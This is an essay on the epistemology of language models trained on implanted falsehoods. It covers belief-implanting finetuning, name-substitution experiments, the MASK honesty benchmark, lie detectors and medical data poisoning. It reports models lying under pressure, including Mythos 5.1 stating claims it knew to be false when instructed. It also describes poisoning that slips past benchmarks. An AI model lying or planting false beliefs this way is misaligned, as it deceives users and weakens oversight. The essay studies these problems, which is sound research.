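Krestnikov found in mathematics experiments that training generally didn't filter out consistent errors. He also altered real text, using software to find the names in 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia and replacing them in two ways. Consistent substitution used one mapping throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Random substitution replaced each name with a random one of the same type, which broke the usual connections between names.

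He trained small models on mixtures of half original and half altered paragraphs. He then gave them 2,000 new paragraphs, each paired with its altered version, and counted how often each model assigned a higher average probability to the original.

| Parameters | Original preferred, consistent substitution | Original preferred, random substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 48.7% | 69.5% |
| 12 million | 46.6% | 70.7% |
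| 26 million | 46.4% | 71.5% |
| 86 million | 45.9% | 71.4% |

Krestnikov draws no conclusion from the last column, although it seems to show that models favor truth over scattered error. A typical paragraph has eight names to replace, each with many possible replacements, so a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would favor the original in nearly every pair. With consistent substitution, each paragraph has only one false version, so such a model would favor the original in 50% of pairs, and the models tested showed no preference for the truth. The altered paragraphs were about 28 characters longer on average in both conditions, so length doesn't explain the difference between the columns.

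Krestnikov also tested paragraphs with a single name, comparing versions of equal length. Models trained on the consistent mixture gave the original version 52.4% of the probability, while models trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave it roughly 70%. The mixture seems to have removed most of the preference for the original that ordinary text produces, though the test used only 25 such paragraphs per model.

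Now suppose someone trained a model only on the consistently altered paragraphs. From "France is a republic", it learns "Japan is a republic". Does it have a false belief about Japan, or a true belief about France under another name? ("Paris is the capital of France" would be no help, since it becomes "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", which is true on either reading.)

Davidson's interpreter would take the model's "Japan" to refer to France, because nearly everything the model accepts about "Japan" is true of France, and it accepts these things because people wrote about France. A view on which meaning depends on relations among concepts supports the same answer, because "Japan" has the place in this model that "France" has in an ordinary one. If every name has its own replacement, the corpus is Wikipedia in cipher. If the replacements didn't fit together, for example if "France" became "Japan"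 but "French" became "Brazilian", it would be less clear which country the model was referring to.

The argument that "Japan" still refers to Japan is that the replacement word came from ordinary English, where it names Japan. Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with names drawn at random. Given a sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which they consider meaningful but false. By the same reasoning, "Japan is a republic" is false. But their program resembles Krestnikov's random substitution, where "Japan" can't be a code for anything because it lacks the regular new use that consistent substitution gives it.

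The first answer therefore seems to fit the model's beliefs better, although the model's sentences would mislead any user who read them as ordinary English. A reliabilist can then count those beliefs as both true and reliably formed. The model would be a poor example of a demon's victim, because its error would be in the names it uses rather than in its beliefs about the world.

The models that Krestnikov actually trained are different, because half of their training paragraphs use "Japan" to refer to Japan. No single reading of the name makes both halves true. The unaltered half also connects the word with its ordinary use, which makes it more natural to treat the altered half as false claims about Japan.

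The models might instead have learned "Japan" as an ambiguous word. Mandelkern and Linzen cite evidence that a model's internal representations of an ambiguous word, such as "kiwi" (a fruit or a bird), form a separate cluster for each meaning. Krestnikov kept the weights of his Wikipedia models, so researchers could check whether "Japan" forms two clusters, one for each kind of paragraph. If it does, most of what a model has learned about "Japan" may be true in one sense or the other. If it doesn't, the model has absorbed conflicting claims about one country. Scores near 50% are no evidence that it favors either set of claims, so it may have no stable belief that Japan is a republic.

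### Deception that starts late

The 450°F and Indonesia models first learned from a huge amount of ordinary text, then from a much smaller set of fabricated documents that used the same vocabulary. This makes them like the victim in Juan Comesaña's switching case. She has thirty years of contact with real things before the demon deceives her, so she can still think about them, and her new beliefs are false.

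Likewise, "Indonesia" already referred to Indonesia before finetuning. An interpreter who found thousands of the model's other claims about the country to be true would have no reason to reinterpret the name to make one claim about BRICS true. Davidson's argument allows for particular mistakes like this. The objection that a deceived thinker wouldn't share our thoughts therefore doesn't remove the problem for finetuned models. Their false beliefs are about the same things as other people's beliefs, and we still have to decide whether those false beliefs are justified.

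Home-world reliabilism can allow that the model's false beliefs are justified. The model's home world is the one in which people use these words and write mostly accurate text, and learning from text is reliable there. But reliability in the home world is only necessary for justification, and the model doesn't meet this condition if the relevant process is learning from documents written to implant a falsehood, which is unreliable in the home world too.

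The Internet Encyclopedia notes two odd results in the human case. First, the start of the demon's deception makes no important difference to whether the victim's beliefs are justified. Second, the victim is right if she thinks her new beliefs are justified, but wrong if she infers that they come from reliable processes. A finetuned model that assessed its own beliefs could be in the same position.

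Altschul thinks ordinary reliabilism can handle a recent victim. Her past beliefs about red cubes were mostly true, and a few false beliefs don't make the process that produced them unreliable. This reply is harder to apply to the Indonesia model, which had no earlier beliefs about Indonesia's withdrawal. Altschul would have to rely on the track record of a broader process, such as learning from text, which brings back the generality problem.

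If the deception lasts many years, Altschul suggests, the thoughts of the victim in the vat would come to be about the computer, or about nothing. To refute reliabilism, an internalist needs a period when the victim's belief-forming process has already become unreliable but her thoughts are still about the same things as before. Altschul doubts that internalists can show that such a period exists, since it is unclear when either change happens.

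Developers could use finetuning to add false claims about hundreds of unrelated drugs, treaties and elections. Each new belief would be false as soon as the model acquired it, but the words would still refer to the same things. Scattered falsehoods don't give the words a stable new cause to refer to, as the vat's computer does for thoughts about red cubes. With enough of these falsehoods, the model could become unreliable about drugs while still having beliefs about drugs. The 20 falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted in one model are far too few to make it unreliable in general, but nothing about reference seems to rule out implanting more.

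### Names that refer to nothing

Some fabricated documents are about things that don't exist, such as the Swiss hedge fund in the Fibonacci model's output. Suppose the documents also name the fund's founder as Elsa Brandt, who doesn't exist either. When the model outputs "Brandt studied physics," who is that sentence about?

Gottlob Frege distinguished a name's reference, the object it stands for, from its sense, which later writers describe as a way of determining that object. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "Odysseus", a name with a sense but perhaps no reference, which makes it doubtful whether a sentence containing it is true or false. Gareth Evans was stricter about thoughts that purport to pick out a particular object in view, such as "That cube is red", and held that without the object there is no thought. Altschul notes that other philosophers disagree.

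If a similar rule applies to names, the model has no belief about Brandt that could be justified or unjustified. But it may still have beliefs that don't depend on her name, such as the belief that a physicist founded a certain kind of hedge fund in Switzerland. That belief can be false, and the model's other information may support it well or poorly.

A same-weights pair is also harder to build around Brandt than around Indonesia, which exists in both worlds. Brandt exists in one world, where the documents describe her accurately, but not in the other, so "Brandt" would refer to someone for only one of the copies. A content externalist could therefore deny that the copies' beliefs match, and mentalism would then not imply that those beliefs are equally justified. A mentalist could reply that only the sense of "Brandt" matters to justification, and that the copies share it.

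A name's origin also matters. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models can invent names for new things, and that earlier human use can't explain how those names refer. They take this as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions of their own. The language model that writes the fabricated documents may invent a name like Brandt's while adding realistic detail. If it does, "Brandt" traces back only to that model, whereas "Indonesia" in the same documents traces back through human writers to a country.

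## Whether the deceived are justified or only excused

A reliabilist can deny that a finetuned model's false beliefs are justified even if they are about the same things as people's beliefs. It is harder for a reliabilist to explain why Vicki, the demon's victim, seems justified to so many people. Some externalists answer that she has an excellent excuse for her beliefs, and that people mistake the excuse for a justification.

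### Falling short without fault

Cohen's case against reliabilism depended on treating justification as normative, meaning that it concerns how people ought to form beliefs. He took this to mean that facts a believer has no way of knowing can't affect whether a belief is justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that permissibility is normative too, and that people often do what isn't permitted because, through no fault of their own, they don't know the relevant facts. *Radical Externalism* (Srinivasan 2020) gives the example of a driver who carefully backs out of a driveway and kills a neighbour's dog. The driver may have an excuse for killing the dog, but has no justification.

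In 1957 J. L. Austin urged philosophers to pay attention to this common-sense distinction. Littlejohn explains in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses* that someone who offers a justification claims to have had sufficient reason for what they did, while someone who offers an excuse admits they lacked it but denies that they deserve blame. An externalist can likewise say that Vicki breaks a rule, such as "believe only what comes from a reliable process", without being at fault.

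Failing in an objective duty need not make someone blameworthy. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle has failed to do what she ought to have done, yet she took as much care as anyone could ask. The same reply applies to internalists who might object that Vicki has not failed in a duty, on the grounds that anyone who does so deserves blame and nobody would blame her.

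This makes it consistent to call Vicki both blameless and unjustified, but it doesn't show that she is unjustified. Littlejohn adds that the intuition can't show that she is justified either. We think someone deserves an excuse only if we see something good in how they acted, so we would react favourably to Vicki whether she was justified or only excused. Littlejohn thinks we should decide by working out which norms govern belief, and Cohen's argument doesn't address that question.

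Littlejohn holds that only true beliefs can be justified. The Indonesia model's belief about BRICS would then be unjustified simply because it is false. Kelly has a good counterexample. In it, you watch someone flip a coin, apparently fairly, and it lands heads a million times in a row. The coin is in fact fair, so your evidence is misleading. But it would be absurd to say that you should suspend judgement about whether the coin is biased, so a false belief can be fully rational.

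### Two kinds of justification, or two things to assess

In 1988 Goldman proposed a compromise between the two sides. He held that a belief is strongly justified only if the process that produced it is reliable in the believer's environment, and weakly justified if the process is unreliable there but the believer is blameless. Norma, the ordinary thinker, has strong justification, and Vicki, who is deceived, has weak justification.

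Laurence BonJour objected that Goldman's answer misses the intuition that the demon's victims are "at least as justified in their beliefs as we are in ours". Goldman gives the victims weak justification, which Norma can't share because it requires an unreliable process. The Internet Encyclopedia considers a simple repair that counts every blameless belief as weakly justified. Norma and Vicki would then both have weak justification, and Norma would also have strong justification. But a brainwashed person can also be blameless and unreliable, so neither kind of justification would capture Robert Audi's point that Vicki has more in her favour.

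Kent Bach and Mylan Engel proposed instead that we assess the believer and the belief separately. Bach calls the believer's standing "personal justification", but he doesn't mean what Lehrer and Cohen meant, which was coherence with what a person accepts. A reliabilist can then agree that Vicki is justified in believing that there is a tree ahead, because she reasons as carefully as Norma does, and deny that her belief is justified, because it came from an unreliable process.

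Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel objected that this is contradictory, because if someone is justified in believing something, it follows that their belief is justified. Kelly's statement of Cohen's verdict is also inconsistent with the split, since it describes both the victims and their beliefs as rational.

On Bach and Engel's proposal, a language model is justified in believing that Indonesia withdrew only if it handled the information about Indonesia well, however well it handles everything else. The proposal is tempting for language models because developers already assess a model as a whole separately from its individual answers, but a good overall record isn't the kind of justification Bach and Engel had in mind.

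### Williamson on excuses

On the knowledge view of justification, which Littlejohn, in *A justification for excuses*, discusses, a belief is justified if and only if it constitutes knowledge. Timothy Williamson defends a view of this kind, and says that the victim of a sceptical scenario has "a cast-iron excuse" for believing falsely. Egeland replies with three victims of deception, which he takes from James Pryor:

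- A man who ignores how things look to him and believes whatever he likes is neither blameless nor justified.
- A man who tries to follow his evidence, but fails because of brainwashing or a drug that disrupts his reasoning, is blameless but unjustified.
- A man who succeeds in following his misleading evidence seems both blameless and justified.

Williamson's view puts the brainwashed man and the successful reasoner in the same category. Egeland thinks this overlooks an important difference, because only the brainwashed man has reasoned badly.

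Williamson later connected excuses with dispositions by distinguishing three norms of belief. Roughly, the primary norm is to believe only what you know, the secondary norm is to be generally disposed to comply with the primary one, and the tertiary norm is to believe what someone with that disposition would believe in your situation. According to Dykstra's summary in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, a belief that satisfies the primary norm is justified, while one that satisfies only the tertiary norm is excused.

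Egeland tests this with one of Williamson's examples. Connie is a competent mathematician, but a device is scrambling her short-term memory, and she confidently announces that 179 both is and isn't prime. She still has her good dispositions, so on this account she should be excused, just as Vicki is. Yet Vicki's belief that there is a tree ahead seems far better than Connie's contradiction.

Williamson's argument relies on beliefs that satisfy the tertiary norm but seem unjustified. Dykstra also argues that, once we state the norm carefully, these beliefs don't satisfy it. This seems right about Connie, since a competent mathematician would not normally accept a contradiction about 179. But Williamson then needs another reason to say that satisfying the tertiary norm only excuses a believer, because Vicki does satisfy it and an internalist could say that she is therefore justified.

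Egeland infers that the successful reasoner must be justified because he is better off than someone who is merely blameless. Littlejohn replies on Williamson's behalf that Vicki could simply have a better excuse than the brainwashed man, since Austin's excuses include accidents, slips and being under someone's influence, and these don't all work in the same way. Madison answers that internalists can broaden their premise to say that Vicki isn't merely blameless, excused or exempt from blame, and concludes in *On justifications and excuses* (2018) that the appeal to excuses fails. The broader premise makes the argument valid, but someone who thinks that Vicki is merely excused will reject it, so it is unlikely to change many minds.

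Littlejohn also argued that if a justified belief that an act is permissible makes the act justified, and people judge acts partly by external facts, they should judge beliefs the same way. Egeland denies that a justified belief has to make the act justified. He imagines a president who launches a nuclear attack because trusted advisers say, wrongly, that a hostile country is close to building nuclear weapons. The president's belief is justified, but he should not have attacked and may even deserve some blame. By the same reasoning, calling the 450°F model's belief justified would not mean approving of the oven code it writes.

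### If evidence is what one knows

Williamson also holds that a person's evidence is everything they know and nothing else. Kelly sees several advantages in this view. It fits the way climate scientists cite the retreat of glaciers as evidence, not their own experiences of reading about it. It also allows people to share evidence. If all the jurors know that the defendant's fingerprints are on the weapon, they have the same piece of evidence.

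But Vicki knows almost nothing about her surroundings, so she would have almost no evidence for her beliefs about them. In 2000 Williamson suggested that such a person still has some evidence, because she knows how things appear. Kelly replies that people rarely form beliefs about appearances. When you see a red wall, you normally just believe that there is a red wall. Kelly imagines two of the demon's victims. Their beliefs about walls are equally sensitive to how things look, but only one of them also forms beliefs about how things look. It seems wrong to call only that one rational. Williamson has since given up the claim that the victims' evidence supports their false beliefs, and now says that we judge those beliefs favourably because good dispositions produced them.

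Kelly's objection is even stronger for a trained model. The Indonesia model doesn't remember its documents, so it can't use the fact that many reports described a withdrawal as evidence. It is like the victim who has beliefs about walls but none about appearances. However, the model can know that a search result in its context window describes a withdrawal, even if the report is a forgery. If evidence is knowledge, a deceived model can therefore have evidence from its current conversation but little or none from its training.

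Nico Silins raised another problem. If people should be as confident as their evidence warrants, then Norma should be more confident than Vicki that she has hands, because she has more evidence. This advice is hard for people to follow, and the two copies in a same-weights pair could not follow it. Given the same input, they assign the same probability to Indonesia's withdrawal, and identical further training would leave them equally confident.

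Kelly's own position, which he calls inclusive pluralism, is that evidence includes knowledge but also some states that aren't knowledge. His example is a headache. The pain itself, rather than some proposition about it, justifies you in believing that you have one. If pain can be evidence, then so can the way a wall looks, whether or not the wall is there. Vicki therefore has enough evidence to be rational. Norma has more, and Kelly thinks the extra evidence matters mainly because it lets her know things, not because it makes her beliefs rational.

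On this view, both copies of the Indonesia model could be justified while only the copy in the world where Indonesia withdrew had knowledge. This seems a better description of the pair than Williamson's, but Silins's objection may still apply, since one copy has more evidence than the other. A mentalist who insists that the copies are exactly equally justified will also not accept this view without an explanation of why the extra evidence doesn't affect justification.

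### People whose surroundings mislead them

Kelly argues that Vicki is rational by comparing the demon to a murderer who frames a butler. The murderer plants the butler's fingerprints and DNA, and leaves incriminating searches on his computer. The plan works because the detectives respond rationally to evidence. If they chose suspects out of prejudice, planting evidence would be pointless. The demon does the same thing on a larger scale, so Kelly concludes that its victims are as rational as the detectives.

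Srinivasan describes a victim who seems less justified. Radha lives in rural India, and her husband regularly beats her. Her parents, elders and friends all agree that a wife who is beaten must be at fault. Radha has thought hard about this and believes she deserves the beatings. Srinivasan judges that Radha is excused for believing this but not justified, because a patriarchal ideology has cut her off from the moral facts. Yet Radha follows the testimony and reasons available to her just as a brain in a vat follows its experiences. Srinivasan argues that internalists who call the brain justified must explain why Radha isn't, and that mentalists face the same problem as access internalists.

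Johnson King (2020), in *Radical Internalism*, replies that Radha's case is unlike that of the brain in a vat. The brain in a vat seems justified because its experiences are just like those of someone whose beliefs are true. Radha has no such counterpart, because nobody exactly like her deserves to be beaten. Johnson King also thinks Radha's belief may be somewhat justified if she has really tried to find the truth.

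Srinivasan had anticipated the point about counterparts. She imagines an early chemist who tests a contaminated sample and gets evidence that water isn't H₂O. There is no possible world in which water isn't H₂O, but the chemist's evidence still supports the false conclusion. This example convincingly answers anyone who says that evidence can't support something impossible. But it doesn't fully answer Johnson King, who argues that the brain seems justified because we compare it with an undeceived duplicate.

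People may also be reluctant to call Radha justified because her belief is so harmful. Srinivasan tries to rule this out with a case that goes against her own politics, in which a man correctly rejects his left-wing community's beliefs about abortion, and she still finds him justified. But she also describes a woman who wrongly believes, based on her friends' testimony, her instincts and her careful reasoning, that she deserves the last slice of cake. Srinivasan suspects that internalists would be readier to call this belief justified. She thinks this is because, when ideological distortion of people's beliefs serves to oppress them, we care more about the distortion than about how well they reasoned. This may correctly describe how people judge such cases, but it suggests that they would be more lenient about misleading testimony on ordinary subjects.

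Egeland supports this with the example of Jane. All her life, people she rightly trusts on religious matters have taught her a false doctrine about how to enter paradise. Egeland finds it clear that she is justified in believing it. The blog post *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"* agrees with Srinivasan about Radha but doubts that this helps externalism. Critics said only that externalist theories give the wrong verdict in some cases, such as the brain in a vat, and a right verdict about Radha doesn't correct a wrong one about the brain.

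### Which of them a model resembles

A model with an implanted claim could be like Vicki, like a brainwashed person or like Radha. Which one it is most like depends largely on what it had already learned and how researchers implanted the claim.

The 450°F model is closest to the brainwashed man in Pryor's list. It had good evidence for 350°F and still knows that this is the common advice, but training has made it give the other answer. Models that believed documents labelled as false are also close to the brainwashed man. A detective who learned that someone had planted the fingerprints would stop relying on them, but these models still believed the more plausible claims in the documents. So the researchers who trained them didn't need them to respond rationally to evidence, whereas Kelly's murderer needs the detective to do so.

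The Indonesia model is harder to classify if its documents had no warnings. It came to its belief much as Radha and Jane did, from many apparently separate sources that agreed and gave reasons. More reflection may not help it, just as it didn't help Radha. When Slocum and colleagues made a model reason for longer, it sometimes moved towards the falsehood. Unlike Radha, though, the Indonesia model has a possible duplicate whose belief is true, and whether Indonesia joined BRICS has nothing to do with oppression. Jane is therefore probably the best comparison, and the model mostly lacks the features that make Radha's belief seem unjustified.

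The warned models raise a doubt about this comparison. If training would have produced the belief with or without warnings, perhaps the apparent reasons in the documents did little to produce it, and the unwarned model is only superficially like Jane. But Slocum and colleagues found that a claim's plausibility before training affected how well training instilled it, as we would expect if the model's other information played some part.

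Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, could resemble Radha more closely. Many writers of that period took for granted that women were unsuited to public life. If talkie believes this, its belief comes from a society that had an interest in spreading it. But talkie's corpus presumably also includes work by people who argued the opposite.

Krestnikov's algebra models share a different feature with Radha. If a model has learned to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* to 2*x* + 5, its duplicates would be wrong in every world. But its error is easier to find than Radha's. If *x* is 1, the original expression equals 17 and the model's answer equals 7, so a model that could do the arithmetic could detect that something was wrong. Some philosophers say Radha could also discover her error by reflection alone. Srinivasan finds this implausible, but it is quite plausible for algebra, provided the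 corpus hasn't also taught the model false arithmetic.

### Systems that nobody can blame

An excuse removes blame that would otherwise be appropriate. If someone hides a heater beside a thermometer and it reads too high, we don't excuse the thermometer, because we would never have blamed it. Language models may also be things that can't appropriately be blamed or excused, even if the people who chose their training text can be.

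If so, every model is blameless whatever it believes. On the repaired version of Goldman's account, all of its beliefs would be weakly justified, including its belief in a citation it had just made up. Suppose again that researchers train two models on the same false documents with the same warnings, and only one of them becomes less confident. Both are blameless, so we can't use blamelessness to judge which of them handled the warnings better.

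This creates difficulties for both sides. Cohen defended Vicki by pointing out that she isn't responsible for facts she couldn't have known. That is no particular credit to a model that isn't responsible for anything, so an internalist has to argue from how well the model's beliefs fit its evidence, as Kelly does. An externalist can't explain a favourable judgement about the deceived copy by saying that we are excusing it, because if we never thought of blaming it and still judge that it did as well as its duplicate, we must be responding to something other than an excuse.

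We may call a deceived subject justified because we imagine ourselves in its place. Srinivasan cites a 2013 study by Jennifer Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar, who found that more empathetic people were more willing to call the characters in sceptical scenarios justified. Readers who feel less empathy for a model than for Vicki may therefore judge it more harshly for reasons unrelated to its evidence.

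We may instead be responding to good dispositions, which something can have without being open to blame. Srinivasan points out that for Aristotle, the central normative question was whether something is a good example of its kind, and we can ask this about a thermometer as well as a citizen. A sound thermometer beside a hidden heater is still better than a broken one that gives the same reading. Williamson's dispositional account could apply to models in the same way, so that a false belief is "excused" when a good disposition produced it in bad circumstances.

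An excuse in this sense requires that the model be disposed to learn well from text. Such a model would presumably accept accurate documents and reject equally plausible ones that carried a clear warning. The models in Slocum and colleagues' experiments mostly failed to reject the documents with warnings, so they seem to lack this disposition. A model of the same design trained in the same way on documents without warnings may lack it too, since it would have believed the claim even if the documents had carried warnings. A mentalist could still call the unwarned model's belief justified.

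## How to evaluate a model trained on falsehoods

Even if nobody can blame a language model for a false belief, its developers have to decide whether to release it, and users have to decide whether to rely on it. They don't have to settle what justification is first. Much of the dispute between internalists and reliabilists is about which facts matter, and an evaluator can investigate those facts separately by asking four questions:

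- Accuracy: are the model's answers true?
- Honesty: does it say what it believes?
- Reasoning: does it draw sensible conclusions from the information it has, and revise them when it meets good contrary evidence?
- Sourcing: was its training text trustworthy?

Reliabilists judge a process by the share of its answers that are true, not by the accuracy of any single answer. Most of them would care about where the training text comes from only because bad text leads to false answers. Goldberg counts the people who provide testimony as part of the process, so for him sourcing matters in its own right.

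Mentalists and access internalists evaluate a model mainly by its reasoning. They would rate the reasoning of two copies with the same weights equally, even if one copy got every disputed answer wrong.

An evaluator has to test whether a model is honest. If it doesn't say what it believes, its answers are poor evidence of its beliefs, and it is hard to judge how well it reasoned its way to them. Honesty isn't central to any theory of justification, though, since people can lie about well-supported beliefs or sincerely state baseless ones.

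### Three ways to give the wrong temperature

One hypothetical model learned that cakes bake at 350°F but recommends 450°F because an oven manufacturer has instructed it to. Another has only ever read that cakes bake at 450°F, in text that shows no sign of fabrication. The two models differ on three of the four questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Honesty | Reasoning | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
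| Finetuned on accurate documents, says 350°F | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Finetuned on fabricated documents, says 450°F | Bad | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Believes 350°F, says 450°F on instruction | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |
| Has only ever read 450°F, says 450°F | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Some of these marks are provisional. The honesty marks for the two finetuned models assume that each has a settled belief and would stick to its figure under pressure. The 350°F model earned its reasoning mark easily, because its documents agreed with the recipes it had already learned. Showing it a forged cookbook would be a harder test. The 450°F model gets a bad reasoning mark because it preferred 450°F despite having plenty of information in favour of 350°F, though it can work out sensibly how a hotter oven would affect a bakery's repair bills. Only its finetuning documents were a bad source, since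 both finetuned models started from the same ordinary text.

A "truthfulness" score that only checks answers against the facts would give the first model full marks and the other three nothing, without distinguishing the liar, the poor reasoner and the misinformed reasoner. It would also reward some lies. If the manufacturer instead told the 450°F model to recommend 350°F, the model would get full marks for contradicting its own belief.

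### Testing whether a model says what it believes

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Let *T* be the truth about some matter, *B* what a model believes about it, and *S* what the model says when it has a reason to lie. Then:

- the model lies if *S* ≠ *B*;
- the model is inaccurate if *B* ≠ *T*.

The full definition of a lie also requires an intent to make someone believe *S*. Ren and colleagues don't test for this intent but try to build it into their scenarios. They measure accuracy by what a model believes, so they would count the model that obeys the manufacturer as accurate but dishonest.

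The benchmark consists of 1,500 scenarios that people wrote to tempt models into saying something false, for instance in a press statement. To find out what a model believes, the researchers ask it a neutral question about the same matter three times. If the matter has a yes-or-no answer, they add two related questions. When the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief and don't count its statement in the scenario as a lie. Other language models sort the responses, and the resulting verdicts agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

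Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and none of the leading models they reported results for was explicitly honest in more than 46% of scenarios. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). So a developer who reported only that a larger model gave more true answers could easily lead readers to think that it also lies less.

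Part of the fall in honesty may come from the scoring. The honesty score is the share of scenarios in which a model does not lie, so evasive answers and missing beliefs both raise it. Larger models answered the neutral questions more consistently, so they had more beliefs to contradict. On Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard for the benchmark, evasive answers and missing beliefs together make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. *Smarter models lie less*, a forum post, objects that a model could rank higher by becoming more evasive or inconsistent.

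The model trained on the inverse cube law gives conflicting answers, so it might well count as having no belief about gravity. MASK would then give it a higher honesty score for this inconsistency.

Newer results don't show a single trend. Scores on the leaderboard range from about 42% to 96%. Llama 3.3 70B, in which Slocum and colleagues implanted most of their claims, scores 52%, so we can't assume that a finetuned version of it reports its beliefs faithfully under pressure. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports tests of seven more models. Accuracy still rose with computation. Most of the models were about as honest as the old trend predicted, or less honest, but two were far more honest than it predicted.

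Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had scored 95.4%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when its instructions called for it. It identified these claims as false in its written reasoning, but made them anyway because it judged that they would do little harm.

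The same model did well on accuracy. Anthropic asked it factual questions on 41 topics without letting it search the web. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 and above every other Claude model. On these two tests it resembles the model that obeys the oven manufacturer much more than the 450°F model, and training it on better text would not fix the moon landing problem.

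### Lying or playing a part

A model that says false things in a made-up scenario might be writing fiction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a MASK scenario in which the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When asked, most of the Google models in the study found MASK's instructions much less plausible than instructions from real users. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them.

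Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's responses with a question meant to take it out of character, and its admissions of having said something false agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases. This suggests that the labels pick out statements GPT-4o itself treats as false, but it doesn't rule out role-play, because an actor who had just played a liar would make the same admissions.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports results on a revised version of the test, which no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. By that standard Grok 4.6 was dishonest in 1.90% of cases and its predecessor, Grok 4.5, in 0.67%. These figures are not comparable with scores on the original test. How much of the difference is due to the models and how much to the new rule is impossible to say without scoring the same responses both ways.

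Pressure can also change what a model believes instead of making it lie. *Difficulties* reports that after Gemini was told it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. The paper suggests that Gemini had come to believe it. Ren and colleagues try to avoid this problem by leaving out scenarios that offer new evidence for the false claim. Otherwise a model that sincerely changed its mind would appear to be lying, because the evaluator would be comparing its present statement with a belief it no longer held.

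### Implanted falsehoods as a test for lie detectors

A lie detector for language models is a method, often a probe, for judging from a model's activations or behaviour whether it is saying something it believes to be false. To test a detector, researchers need statements they can confidently label as lies or as honest. Testing is difficult with ordinary models because their beliefs about well-known subjects are mostly true. Nearly every lie they tell about those subjects is therefore also a falsehood, so a detector that only recognised falsehoods would seem to recognise lies.

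Implanted beliefs could separate the two:

| | The model says 350°F | The model says 450°F |
|---|---|---|
| It believes 350°F | Honest and true | A lie, and false |
| It believes 450°F | A lie, but true | Honest but false |

A detector that reacts to falsehood would flag both cases in the right-hand column, while one that reacts to lying would flag one case in each column. The bottom-left case is especially useful because a model that believed 450°F but said 350°F would give the same answer as an ordinary honest model, so looking up the right temperature wouldn't expose the lie.

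*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that its researchers became less optimistic about this method because they couldn't assume that a model believed the implanted claim. For this reason, the 450°F claim is a poor choice and the Indonesia claim is a better one. Even then, if a detector fails to flag the bottom-left case, the detector might be faulty, or the model might have believed 350°F all along.

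Teaching the model to lie about its implanted belief raises a further problem, because the better it hides the belief, the less its behaviour shows that it has one. The paper suggests using beliefs that affect more than what a model asserts. For example, researchers have trained models to treat the user as a particular gender without revealing this, and the hidden belief still influenced their other responses. In the cake case, a model might tell users 350°F while writing oven code that uses 450°F. This would be better evidence of the hidden belief than its answers alone, although the model could still be role-playing in both tasks.

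Training may also produce behavior too simple to count as deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be reacting to the name, without trying to make her believe anything. Similarly, a stick insect misleads birds without intending to. The paper is mainly concerned with strategic deception, which a detector that works on this simpler behavior might miss.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by using a model's written reasoning to label its lies. Mythos 5.1's statements about the moon landing are easy to label because it wrote in its reasoning that they were false. But this method would label a lie as honest if the model didn't write down its intention to lie. Probes are no better, because if researchers used one to confirm that a model believed the 450°F figure, they couldn't use that label to independently test a lie detector that was also a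 probe.

Even a perfect lie detector would not protect users against sincere error. It should flag neither copy in a same-weights pair, since neither is lying. The user of the deceived copy would therefore get a false answer that the detector did not flag.

### Testing how a model handles evidence

Firmness is a poor measure of good reasoning. In their robustness tests, Slocum and colleagues treated resistance to challenge as a sign of deep belief, but resistance to a good objection is a fault in a model's reasoning.

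Counting how often a model resists bad objections is also not enough. xAI measures sycophancy by how often a model abandons a correct answer and agrees with a user who confidently states a wrong one, and reports a rate of 0.04% for Grok 4.6. This is useful, but a model that ignored everything its users said would get a perfect score. The test also starts from correct answers, so it can't show whether the 450°F model would accept a correction about ovens.

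A fairer test would pair good evidence with bad. Suppose one model gives up its belief in 80% of cases after reading a well-sourced correction, and in 75% after reading a crude forgery. A second model does so in 60% of cases after the correction and 10% after the forgery. The first model accepts more corrections but hardly distinguishes between the two kinds of evidence, with a gap of 5 percentage points compared with 50 for the second. The web-search experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests that their models would also have a small gap.

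The grader also has to judge inferences by the model's own premises. If the 450°F model budgets for frequent oven repairs, a grader who knows only the right temperature will mark the budget as a mistake, even though it follows from what the model believes. Smolin and Wilder's method avoids this problem because it doesn't use the right answers. In their example, a model puts the chance of an event at 60% but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Such a bet is worth taking whenever the chance is above one in three, so the refusal looks inconsistent whether or not the event happens.

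But consistency is only part of good reasoning. A model could accept every bet that makes sense given its belief in 450°F and still have had no good reason for that belief. The paired test matters more to an internalist because it measures how beliefs respond to evidence. Neither test is an established benchmark for models with implanted falsehoods.

### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

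A model can get a good average score despite damage from false training text. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attack that planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, but these models did about as well as uncorrupted ones on the benchmarks that developers commonly use for medical models.

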